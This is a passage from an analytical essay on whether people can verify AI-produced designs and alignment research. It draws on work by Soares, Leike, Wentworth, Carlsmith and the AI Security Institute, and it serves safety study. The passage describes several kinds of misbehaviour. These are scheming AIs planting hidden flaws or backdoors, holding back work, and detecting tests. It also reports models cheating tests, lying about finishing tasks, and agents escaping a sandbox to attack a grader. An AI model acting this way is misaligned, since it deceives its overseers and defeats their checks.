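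### What a measurement leaves out

Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, used a similar method to build a filter meant to let low-frequency signals through and block higher ones. Measurements at its input and output agreed very well with the simulation. The filter lost less than 8% of the power at frequencies up to 7 GHz and blocked more than 99% above 9.5 GHz.

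For a part like this, as with the adder, a little theory extends a few measurements to cases that nobody tested. A fixed piece of metal responds to two signals at once by adding up its responses to each, and any signal is a mixture of pure tones. Someone who measures the response to enough tones can therefore work out the response to every signal in that range of frequencies. The metal also has no memory or power supply, so it can't respond one way for a year and then switch to another.

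The theory covers only what happens at the two connections, and only at the frequencies people measured. The neural network behind the filter predicted responses from 1 to 10 GHz, so the search had no reason to avoid strange behaviour at 30 GHz. There is also the question of where the missing power goes. If a fraction *R* of the power bounces back to the input and a fraction *T* reaches the output, what remains is

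1 − *R* − *T*

Measuring *R* and *T* gives this total but doesn't show whether the power became heat or escaped as radio waves that could disturb a neighbouring circuit.

To see inside the filter, Zhou and colleagues moved a small glass probe across it in steps of 0.45 mm and mapped the electric field just above the metal. At low frequencies, the signal followed a continuous metal path from input to output. Near the cut-off, the field formed standing waves somewhat like those in a conventional filter, so part of the baffling pattern turned out to be fairly familiar. However, the maps cover only four frequencies between 0.2 and 10 GHz and record only electric fields.

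People can confirm that a device does what they want without understanding it. To establish that it does nothing else, they would need to measure every effect that matters, including effects they haven't thought of, or have a theory good enough to rule out the effects they didn't measure. The theory that works for a passive piece of metal doesn't extend to a device with moving parts or its own software. Such a device may be able to detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. A formal proof could rule out a hidden trigger of this kind in a digital circuit, but not one that depends on physics outside the circuit diagram.

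AI may also help people understand designs they find opaque. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 text versions of 22 metal patterns and asked it to describe each as a circuit of standard components, without a calculator or other tools. It correctly worked out how the metal was connected in all 22, but it predicted features of the response at frequencies about 16% too low. People can check such an explanation by comparing simulations of the proposed circuit and the pattern. For the patterns that a search algorithm had produced, this comparison showed that most of the error came from the proposed circuits rather than the model's arithmetic.

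Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven designs that had failed their specifications. The model could change at most twelve squares in each and see the results of five simulations. It improved all seven, and five then met their specifications. In one case, changing two squares cut the loss from 0.80 to 0.46 decibels, close to the 0.42 the model had predicted. Zhou and Sengupta tried each repair only once, in simulation, and didn't compare the model with a simple search under the same limits. They also note that how these patterns work "has received little study", so Sengupta's remark that humans can't understand them may partly reflect that lack of study.

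### When a small trial is enough

An experiment is a good check if the trial is small, contained and reversible, and still represents full use. A radio chip comes close to this ideal. Engineers can test one chip on a laboratory bench and throw it away if it fails. That chip behaves much like a million chips in phones, apart from small manufacturing differences that engineers can measure on a sample.

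A new medicine is harder to check because bodies differ and some effects take years to appear, so drug companies test it in stages. After testing it on cells and animals, they usually give it to between 20 and 100 people to look for obvious harm and find a dose. They then give it to up to several hundred patients to see if it works, and finally to as many as 3,000. The human trials often take six to ten years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them never reach the market. Companies drop some for commercial reasons, but many don't work or turn out to be harmful. Experts had judged every one of these drugs worth testing, so expert judgment alone is a weak check on what a drug will do in the human body.

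Even the last stage misses some side effects. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, the earlier rule for random tests puts its true rate below about 1 in 1,000. There could still be up to 10,000 cases among ten million users. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, because a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The harm was serious, but it was confined to people who had taken the drug, and Merck could stop selling it.

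A small trial may be impossible for a machine that builds copies of itself. If each machine makes one copy a day, a single machine becomes more than a trillion in 40 days. Suppose one copy in a billion has a fault that stops it from responding to the shutdown signal. A trial with a thousand copies would almost certainly show nothing wrong. Building a trillion would produce about a thousand such faults, and the faulty machines would pass them on to their copies. A trial is contained only if every machine stays inside, and reversing an escape would mean finding every machine that got out and all its copies.

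Engineers could make a self-copying machine much easier to test by designing it to need a part that only people can supply. They could then stop the supply and see whether the copying stops. But something outside the laboratory might work in place of the missing part, and the test can't rule that out for every environment.

Arbital's other examples also differ in this respect. If a treatment made someone much more intelligent, a reasoning test would show the improvement in an afternoon. Learning whether the treatment had also changed what she cares about might take years, and by then she might be able to fool her examiners. An uploaded brain is easier to contain, because people could run it slowly on an isolated computer and compare it with what they know of the original person. But at the speed Arbital describes, each upload would live through more than a human lifetime in a week. A trial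 covering one month of an upload's experience wouldn't show what it would be like after that week, since nobody has ever lived that long.

### Soares on safe analogues

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, makes a more general version of this argument. He considers three reasons that people about to launch a powerful AI might have for believing it will carry out a pivotal act safely: they reviewed its plan beforehand, they understand its thinking, or they have seen it succeed at many similar tasks. He expects plan review and past success to fail as assurances for any plan that could end the danger. He thinks the prospects for understanding the AI's thinking are also poor, though he is less sure about that.

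He thinks reviewing a plan fails partly because a real plan is "less like a story and more like a tree". An AI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments and decide what to make once it has the results. The final design doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check it, and people who approve the plan would have to trust the AI's judgement at every later branch. This seems right if the AI carries out the whole plan itself. People could avoid the problem by asking it to stop at each branch and submit a fixed design, but this would take longer and they would still have to judge each design.

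Soares doesn't think a record of success would show that an AI's designs can be trusted, because he hasn't thought of any pivotal action with safe analogues that people could practise on, or heard a realistic proposal from anyone else. He adds that an AI able to design nanotechnology that melts GPUs could probably tell practice from the real thing. Such an AI would have a reason to behave well in practice whatever its goals were.

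A fixed design is easier to test than the AI that made it. A metal filter won't behave differently because it is being tested, and people can examine the same design repeatedly. But the AI may have predicted which tests they would run. People could also rehearse parts of the task. For example, a group with a machine for melting rivals' GPUs could first try it on its own GPUs in a sealed room. That would show that the machine can destroy a chip, but not that it would find every chip that rivals had hidden or leave everything else alone.

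Soares says his view assumes early powerful AI will be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He has trouble picturing a slower transition and says he isn't a good person to ask about one. In the gradual world that Christiano expects, many useful designs would be more like medicines, in that people could try them on a small scale and correct their mistakes. The argument is strongest against a machine that has to work everywhere the first time.

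### Asking only for a simulator

A commenter on *AGI Ruin* took up a challenge to name a pivotal act that people could check. He would ask the AI only for a program that simulates the physics of atoms quickly and accurately. Human engineers would then design nanomachines themselves, wearing headsets that let them see and move the simulated atoms. Their main project would be a scanner that reads a preserved brain in enough detail to emulate it. Emulated copies of alignment researchers could then work much faster than the people building dangerous AI.

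The proposal addresses the air conditioner problem. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary atoms, but they lack a fast way to calculate the results. The AI would do those calculations quickly, so people wouldn't have to accept a design that works by principles they don't know.

One way they could test the simulator is to compare its predictions with measurements of real molecules, keeping some results secret so that the AI couldn't fit its program to them. In 2020 the organizers of a contest did this with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, by testing it on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published.

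The commenter also suggests comparing the new program with a slow one that people trust, and using another program to search for inputs on which the two disagree. People could run the trusted program only on small groups of atoms, because an exact quantum description of 50 particles with two possible states each takes about 10<sup>15</sup> numbers, and every extra particle doubles that. He answers that physics works the same way at every place and time, so people can require the simulator to use the same rule everywhere and then test that rule on small regions for short periods.

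He admits that small errors can grow in a larger simulation. If an error in an atom's position starts at one part in 10<sup>15</sup> and doubles every trillionth of a second, it is as large as the position itself after 50 trillionths of a second. Two honest simulators would therefore disagree about where individual atoms are, even if they agreed about how often a joint in the machine breaks. People would have to compare averages instead, so a small, deliberate bias could go undetected.

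The commenter thinks that an AI would find it very hard to trick engineers into building a particular dangerous machine by giving them false physics, because it would have to anticipate what they were trying to build. That is plausible for a simple, fixed program. But he also worries that the code could contain a hidden optimizer that runs every time someone uses the simulator and searches for a way to escape. Such an optimizer could tailor the simulator's errors to each new design. Even the program's running time could steer engineers towards some designs, so he would demand proof that the code always takes the same time to run.

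A much stronger check would be a machine-checked proof that the fast program always stays within a stated error of the slow one. The slow program, which people already trust, would then be the specification, much as the old version of Bun could be the specification for its port. This would leave a smaller specification gap than any attempt to define a safe nanomachine. Nobody knows whether a fast enough program with such a proof exists. Chemists mostly rely on approximations whose accuracy they have learned from experience.

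Even a perfect simulator would show only how a design behaves under the conditions that engineers choose to simulate. If they simulate a machine only in clean water, they won't learn what it does after ten years in soil. Similarly, even if a scanner recorded every atom of a brain correctly, people might not know which details make a person who she is. The commenter expects an ordinary neural network to work out how the scanned tissue functions, and people would have to check that network separately.

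He also admits that the AI has no particular reason to help and could falsely claim to lack enough computing power. The plan needs an AI strong enough to write the simulator but too weak to manipulate people through the code. He thinks such an AI is plausible but can't show that it's possible. He would much prefer a narrow AI that can only write the simulator, if anyone can build one.

Another commenter generalizes the idea by proposing that the AI build a "platform" that speeds up human work in one field, while people handle the most dangerous steps. He hopes that a design chosen by people is less likely to contain a trap. He considers AlphaFold 2 a primitive platform that is useful and harmless but not powerful enough to be pivotal. He also worries that platforms could speed up the rest of AI research.

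That worry applies to the simulator even if it passes every check. It would be just as accurate for a company designing faster chips to train AI, or for a group designing a weapon. The engineers would have to keep the code secret until they had built the scanner and uploaded the researchers, who would then have to solve alignment before anyone else finished a dangerous AI.

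## Research on aligning stronger AI

Even if the simulator worked perfectly, the uploaded researchers would still have to solve alignment. Asking an AI for the alignment research itself would be more direct. A working method for aligning systems more capable than people would be pivotal on almost any view. In Yudkowsky's view, whoever had one could build a superintelligence that stops hostile ones from arising. Christiano uses alignment research as his example when he rejects the claim that people couldn't verify a pivotal output. Rival companies would also have some reason to adopt a working method, because they want their own systems to do what they intend.

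### The textbook from the future

Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

His example of a simple idea comes from the history of neural networks. Training sends an error signal backwards through a network's layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of its activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. Twenty sigmoid layers shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4<sup>20</sup>, or about a trillion, unless something else compensates. The ReLU function outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is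 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the signal for those inputs.

Researchers took a long time to settle on ReLUs, but anyone given that page of the textbook in 1990 could have tested the idea on a small network within days. If the whole textbook were like this, it would be a checkable output, and Yudkowsky's own example would contradict his claim.

A real textbook from the future would also be reliable regardless of who read it, because it would record what had worked for people who survived to write it down. A textbook written by an AI next year would not record such experience, and its most important chapters would describe how to train a system far more capable than any that exists. People could test the methods on weaker systems first, but a method might work on every system too weak to deceive its trainers and fail on the first one that could deceive them.

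A forger could also hide flaws in chapters that look routine. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which someone can plant in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer can prevent this by supplying the random numbers herself, but if she doesn't know the trick, she will find nothing wrong in the training code and miss the flaw. So a reviewer's ability to spot a forgery depends a lot on which tricks she already knows.

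One commenter on Yudkowsky's list proposed getting the textbook anyway. He would limit the AI to roughly the ability of ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working for twenty years, and have today's experts verify what it wrote. He thinks ten Taos would probably solve alignment, but would find it much harder to alter the proofs so cleverly that a team of experts built an unaligned AI. He would also erase the AI's memory, ask for several more textbooks and compare them, because he doubts that separate copies would all plant the same subtle flaw.

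Another commenter replied that most of the work is puzzling over what an agent is and how one agent can build another that it can trust, rather than proving things. Bob says something close to this about MIRI's research in Arbital's dialogue. A third commenter argued that a safe design must also withstand hackers, so its designer would have to think like an attacker and could therefore probably deceive people. The proposer answered that many people are brilliant at security but hopeless at manipulating anyone.

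He is right about people, but an AI needs technical skill rather than charm to plant a flaw in a textbook that readers don't know how to look for. Comparing textbooks written by several copies of the AI would help against deliberate flaws if the copies couldn't coordinate. It would do little about honest mistakes, because copies of one AI tend to make the same ones.

### Reviewing a paper and writing one

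Leike was leading alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote his post, which defends a plan the company was following. People would build a *minimal viable product*, an AI just good enough to make more progress on alignment than they can, instead of solving the whole problem. It wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned or know much about biology or society. People would mistrust its work and discard anything they couldn't rigorously evaluate. The plan therefore depends on alignment research being easier to evaluate than to produce.

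Leike collects evidence from many fields that work is easier to evaluate than to produce. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes, and if the assessments were uninformative, firms that skipped them would do better. He mentions nutritional supplements as an exception, because buyers can't measure what is in the pills without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of bad ones.

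Leike's most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once sent some papers to two committees. Writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting those rated highly enough for a talk. He calls this an incredibly high rate.

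The 77% is less impressive than it sounds. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree

0.25<sup>2</sup> + 0.75<sup>2</sup> = 62.5%

of the time. If they disagree about 23% of papers, half of those, or 11.5% of the total, are papers that the first committee accepts and the second rejects. That is nearly half of everything the first committee accepts. Reviewers clearly do better than chance, as Leike says, but a developer deciding whether to train a superintelligence would want much better odds. Agreement is also not the same as being right, because both committees may be fond of the same mistake.

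Leike concedes that none of this proves the principle for alignment research, but he adds an argument that doesn't depend on other fields. If alignment work were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again alone. So pessimists about checking AI research ought to be just as pessimistic about human research.

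People who read a human's alignment research rely partly on the author's honesty. A researcher may make mistakes, but out of all the proposals she could have written, she is unlikely to have picked the one that best hides its flaws. Readers lose that protection if the author is an AI trained to win their approval.

### Selecting for what looks good

Wentworth made this objection under an earlier post in which Leike set out the idea of a minimal viable product. He sees the problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

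Christiano answered that how serious a problem Goodhart's law is depends on the field. He put alignment "somewhere in the middle", between mathematics or physics and fields where everything rests on complicated judgements, and said that strands of alignment work vary a lot. This is more cautious than his claim about virtually every domain in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Wentworth replied that the easy fields all have robust mathematical definitions of what people care about, and that nobody has yet found such definitions for alignment.

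Another commenter gave a numerical example of this worry. A proposal is a string of 10,000 binary digits, 2<sup>200</sup> of the possible strings look promising to a reviewer, and 2<sup>100</sup> of those would work. An AI that picked at random among the promising strings would be right once in 2<sup>100</sup> tries, or about once in 10<sup>30</sup>. Selecting more strongly for looking good can't improve these odds, because every string in the pool already looks good, so something else must steer the AI towards the truth.

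Christiano pointed out that the same count applies to human authors. Almost everything persuasive that a person could write about alignment is also wrong, but people don't choose what to write at random. Wentworth said the count leaves out an advantage of human authors, who can inspect their own reasoning as well as the finished document and can trust the process that produced it.

The count is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a reviewer's approval is enough. It can't show that the plan fails, because its result depends entirely on how the AI searches. If the AI gets its ideas by reasoning carefully about the problem, most of the 2<sup>200</sup> strings never come up. The important comparison is how much effort it takes to produce good work versus a convincing fake. Christiano thinks that faking is obviously easier if the reviewer has only a short time, but that with long reviews and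 informed critics it rapidly becomes easier to do the work well. He summarized the opposing view as saying that being better at evaluation hardly helps until you are almost perfect at it, and Wentworth agreed that they had found a crux.

Leike took a position between them. He thinks unassisted people probably won't be able to reject every bad proposal, and he agrees that this will eventually become very hard, but he hopes that people with AI assistants can do it.

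*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) compares delegating alignment research to an AI with an ignorant client hiring an expert. The expert may sell the client something that looks right and conceal its problems. The two may also wrongly believe they have understood each other. Even an honest expert may give up on the client's muddled instructions and build something that seems sensible but isn't what the client wanted. Wentworth expects that the client's ignorance is usually the main obstacle to delegating intellectual work. If he's right, learning more about alignment is one of the best ways for people to prepare to delegate it. Christiano agreed with this last point, because people who are good at alignment know better what to look for.

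### Carlsmith's division of the work

If strands of alignment research differ as much as Christiano says, it makes sense to ask which ones people can check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it.

In *number-go-up* research, they ask whether a clear, quantitative measure improved. Much of the research that makes AI more capable is like this. Some alignment work is too. For example, researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2023 to study how people might supervise an AI smarter than themselves by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

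(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *c* is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and *s* is its accuracy when it learns from the weak model's answers. If these are 60%, 90% and 81%, the strong model has recovered 70% of the gap. An AI can try thousands of training methods, and people can confirm the best score by running that method again. They can do this only because they know the correct answers, which they wouldn't if they were the weak supervisor.

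*Normal science* involves more judgement. People ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is right. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research belongs here, and that humanity's good record with physics and biology is a reason for optimism about checking it. Even Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that you can see the results there and verify that they are good.

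In *conceptual research*, experiments and formal proofs settle little, so people have to rely on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith's typical examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where the record of agreement and clear progress is much weaker. A highly abstract theory such as relativity is not conceptual in this sense, because it predicts things that physicists can measure. Choosing a mathematical definition of "trying to take control" is conceptual, because no proof can establish that the definition captures what people mean.

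Carlsmith wants to use AI first on research that experiments and proofs can check, and to devote much of that labour to studying methods of checking. Automated researchers could plant known flaws in thousands of papers and measure which kinds of AI assistance help human reviewers find them. They could train models to conceal a goal and test whether interpretability tools uncover it. They could also study how an AI that works honestly on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. People would then use the most successful methods to evaluate the conceptual work.

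This order is sensible, and it gives people useful work to do long before anyone settles what an agent is. It may also be enough for a while. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI able to do alignment research as well as the top human experts won't require major conceptual advances that people can't test. One commenter disagreed, and worried that people would unintentionally keep shifting which alignment work has to come before that AI exists and which can come after. People must check any work that comes before it without its help.

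Carlsmith replies to those who think experiments can never teach people enough to align a superintelligence by asking how much untestable conceptual research went into rockets and nuclear reactors. The answer is probably very little. However, rocket engineers learned a great deal from rockets that exploded, whereas people may not get to study a failed superintelligence.

### Judging arguments about alignment

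Carlsmith's plan is weakest where it applies methods tested on checkable work to conceptual work. To test whether a method helps reviewers, researchers need papers with known flaws. They can plant errors in code or statistics, but they have no reference list of flaws for a philosophical argument. A method that finds nine-tenths of planted coding errors might find far fewer of the mistaken assumptions that everyone in the field shares.

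Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote a widely used library of encryption software, has raised a version of this objection for years. He thinks people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. In the discussion under Leike's post, he reversed Leike's argument about convincing others. He said people will find it too easy to persuade developers of a bad alignment proposal, rather than too hard to persuade them of a good one, because informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people all the time. Even if everyone learned to keep looking for flaws, they would still need to know when to stop and run the system.

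Dai gave cryptography as an example. Christiano replied that there is basically no question that recognizing a good cipher is easier than inventing one. Dai asked him to consider AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. Before anyone could recognize a good cipher, cryptographers had to spend decades discovering the attacks it must resist, and nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. Dai guessed that designing AES, once those attacks were known, took perhaps a tenth as much work as discovering them.

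The effort of checking should therefore include the work of building up the knowledge that reviewers use, since a single review may be quick only because the field has already done that work. Mathematicians have had more than two thousand years to work out what a valid proof looks like, while alignment researchers have had a few decades and don't agree on what counts as progress. Dai's argument doesn't rule out AI helping to build this knowledge. Christiano thinks that many historical failures in cryptography had fairly obvious gaps, which people would have looked into if labour had been cheap.

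Carlsmith also quotes a blunter argument from Yudkowsky. People interested in AI risk have spent ten years trying to decide whether to believe him or Christiano, and they still can't agree, although both men are honest and human. He asks how they would do any better with arguments from an alien that may be lying. This is a fair point about that debate, which depends mostly on forecasts that nobody can test yet, but it applies less to a method that people can try on real systems.

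### Errors that nobody intends

All this becomes harder if the AI is *scheming*, which means secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. Carlsmith wonders whether a team of Einsteins could have led all of physics astray if other physicists had been watching for it. He thinks experiments and formal proofs leave much less room for sabotage than purely verbal arguments do. But a schemer could also hold back its best work, and checking the research it hands over would not reveal what it withheld.

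In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even without sabotage. They describe a programme in which people and many copies of one AI agent research how to align the agent's successor. The work ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the successor, and it helps to assess the one after that.

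The chain depends on every assessment being right. If each assessment independently had a 1% chance of wrongly approving a schemer, a chain of twenty would have about an 18% chance of approving at least one. An approved schemer would then help to assess the next system.

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. A *fuzzy task* has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, everyone can see whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can say exactly what makes it show one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement on them is systematically wrong.

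Alignment research contains many tasks whose outputs are hard to verify, because researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. They have to test substitutes, such as how often a model gives honest answers in an evaluation, and then judge what the results imply. Even work that looks well defined requires many such judgements. An agent looking for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up a realistic situation and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

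In ordinary science, later work usually corrects errors of judgement before they do much harm, as it did with the nineteenth-century belief in an aether that carried light waves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't safely rely on such correction, because an overly optimistic assessment can lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

They also expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find than a person's, partly because training on human approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss. Some may be mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, where the model being tested can read the name. Reviewers will also have many more papers to read, and may not be able to follow some of the arguments.

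Current models give some support to this. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such a task in 29%. Because the researchers had made the tasks impossible, they knew that any claim of success was false. The figures show that models will present failures as successes, but not how often this happens in work where nobody knows the answer.

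The paper is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. It argues that undetected errors could make an assessment badly wrong, but it includes no experiment to measure how often they would. The argument seems right about the mechanism, though it doesn't show how large the problem is.

### Five tests with the same blind spot

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. Suppose that developers run five tests on a new AI, and that each would miss a scheming AI 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

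0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. If they all fail in the same cases, the chance is 20%, and the last four tests have added nothing.

Real tests will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. For example, all five might rely on the assumption that an AI's stated reasoning reveals its plans. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case all five miss, and that otherwise they fail independently, each about 11% of the time. Each test alone still misses a schemer about 20% of the time, but the chance that all five miss is slightly over 10%, more than 300 times what it would be if the tests were fully independent.

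This makes a large difference to what developers should believe. Say they start out thinking that the AI is as likely to be scheming as not, and that an honest AI always passes. If *p* is the chance that a schemer passes all five tests, the probability that an AI which has passed them is scheming is

*p* / (1 + *p*)

The chance that all the tests miss the schemer is 0.03% if they are independent, about 9% with the shared assumption, and about 17% if they are fully correlated. Developers can't fix the problem by running more tests of the same kind, because even a hundred of them would still have a 10% chance of all missing the schemer. Spending the same effort on checking whether the assumption is true would help much more.

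Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure, rather than an error in a single piece of research. They expect shared blind spots to be common because agents with the same weights and training have the same habits of thought, human reviewers share biases, and a whole field may rely on one framework. Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others will be unknown. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new AI learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

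Developers could assume the worst and use only the best test's miss rate, 20%, since the chance that all five tests miss can't be higher than that. This is safe if the 20% is right, but only a better single test could then lower the estimate. The rate may also not apply to a new AI, because researchers would have measured it on weaker models or on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, and the new AI may hide its goals in some other way. An agent could instead select the few most important papers, so that people had fewer connections to consider, but they would then be trusting its selection.

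### Debate and decomposition

If unassisted people can't judge an assessment, perhaps AI can help them. Leike describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a model that wrote critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in a piece of text than they found alone. He took this as a good sign because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. His team also compared the flaws a model could recognize with the flaws it mentioned when asked. The gap was surprisingly small, which suggests the models left out few of the flaws they could recognize, but it didn't shrink as the models got bigger.

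In *recursive reward modelling*, the method Leike favours, people train AI assistants on small tasks that they can evaluate, then use those assistants to help evaluate larger tasks. *Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, has two AIs argue against each other before a human judge.

The judge in a debate doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose an AI defends a conclusion with an argument of about a million steps. It divides the argument into two halves and states what each establishes. Its opponent picks the half it thinks contains a mistake, and the first AI divides that half in two. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million, after twenty rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check. If the argument contains a mistake and the opponent knows where it is, the opponent wins.

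In a debate, a dishonest AI can construct an argument that both sides are sure contains a mistake, though neither can find it. Leike gives the simple example of an AI that falsely claims a large number is prime. Quick tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing any of its divisors, so an honest opponent who must refute the claim by producing a divisor still has to factor the number. Leike answers that the opponent can explain how the quick test works, and people can accept that as evidence. If an AI has only an intuition and can't give any evidence for it, people should discard the work.

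In 2025 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate that partly solves the general problem. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick an estimate to challenge. The three researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates for the parts don't add up to a large error about the whole. The result is a theorem about idealized judges and debaters rather than an experiment with people.

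Irving also co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, which describes what debate can't yet do. Existing methods rely on a person judging each small question correctly, but some of the small questions in alignment are fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new one. Bowkis and colleagues think that dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the parts when uncertainty about one is connected to uncertainty about another, as with the five tests.

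People could avoid judging fuzzy tasks directly by training an AI on related tasks that they can score. For example, to teach it to design experiments that reveal dishonesty, they could have it predict the results of existing honesty tests. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that this teaches the AI only what those tests measure. If the tests are poor measures of honesty, an AI can learn to predict their results perfectly and still be bad at designing better tests. People would also have to be able to judge the harder task to find out whether the skill had transferred.

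Researchers can test some of these methods now by choosing problems whose answers are hidden from the judge but known to somebody else. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts a task that an expert can mark, or giving an agent the notes from a finished research project it hasn't seen and comparing its conclusions with the project's. They also propose a contest in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would provide a quantitative test of Christiano's claim that faking good work becomes harder than doing it once reviewers have enough time and help. The results would cover only errors that today's models can invent, so people would still have to guess how much worse their reviewers would do against a more capable author.

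## Evidence and monitoring tools for agreements on AI

Alignment research is hard to judge partly because its conclusions concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. Evidence that an existing system is dangerous is easier to judge, because anyone with access to the system can repeat the test. Christiano lists convincing demonstrations of the risk among the ways aligned AI could help, and they may be the best candidate for an output that is both checkable and powerful. A demonstration works by convincing people, and rivals who can't repeat it will suspect a trick. Similarly, a tool for monitoring an agreement is useless unless both sides can check the tool.

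### Evidence that a system is dangerous

Suppose a company reports that one of its models sometimes copies itself to an outside computer while doing routine work. A sceptical laboratory or government would need the same version of the model, the same instructions and tools, and the rule for deciding what counts as copying to repeat the experiment. If researchers had trained the model to misbehave, the sceptics would also need to know how, because the behaviour might never arise in ordinary training.

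Laboratories trying to reproduce the company's result would also need to know how many attempts the company made. If the model copies itself once in 1,000 runs, a laboratory that tries 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen and may conclude that the company made it up. It would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. The company might also have tried 5,000 sets of instructions and published the most alarming result, so the laboratory should write some variations of the instructions itself.

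An untrusted AI could do much of the searching by trying millions of situations until it found one in which another model misbehaves. People could then run that case themselves, so they could check the result without trusting the AI, just as they can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. The AI's motives could still affect what it leaves out, and it might report every dangerous model except itself.

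A rival government may be able to test a company's model even though the company won't hand it over. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. The participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them, without revealing the data to each other. A government could test a company's model this way and keep its questions secret, so the company couldn't train the model to pass. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models today, but he wouldn't rely on it against a determined great power.

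In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) wants safety tests to be public and standardized. That would make them easier to repeat, but also easier to train for. Publishing the method and keeping some of the questions secret would be a reasonable compromise.

Evidence of danger has already changed one company's plans. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an isolated OpenAI test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) and work on its next model, Astra. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives a different reason for a pause, saying that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely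 good at hacking. In both accounts, people ran the tests and interpreted the results, and no AI had set out to demonstrate a risk.

The company paused for weeks because of clear evidence of a dangerous ability. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The people running the tests reported that they could not judge Astra's safety, but the company still went ahead with the release.

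Evidence like this will get harder to collect as models get better at recognizing tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of them, tests will show a rate of 1%. If its successor recognizes all of them, tests will show a rate of 0%, even if it behaves just as badly in real use.

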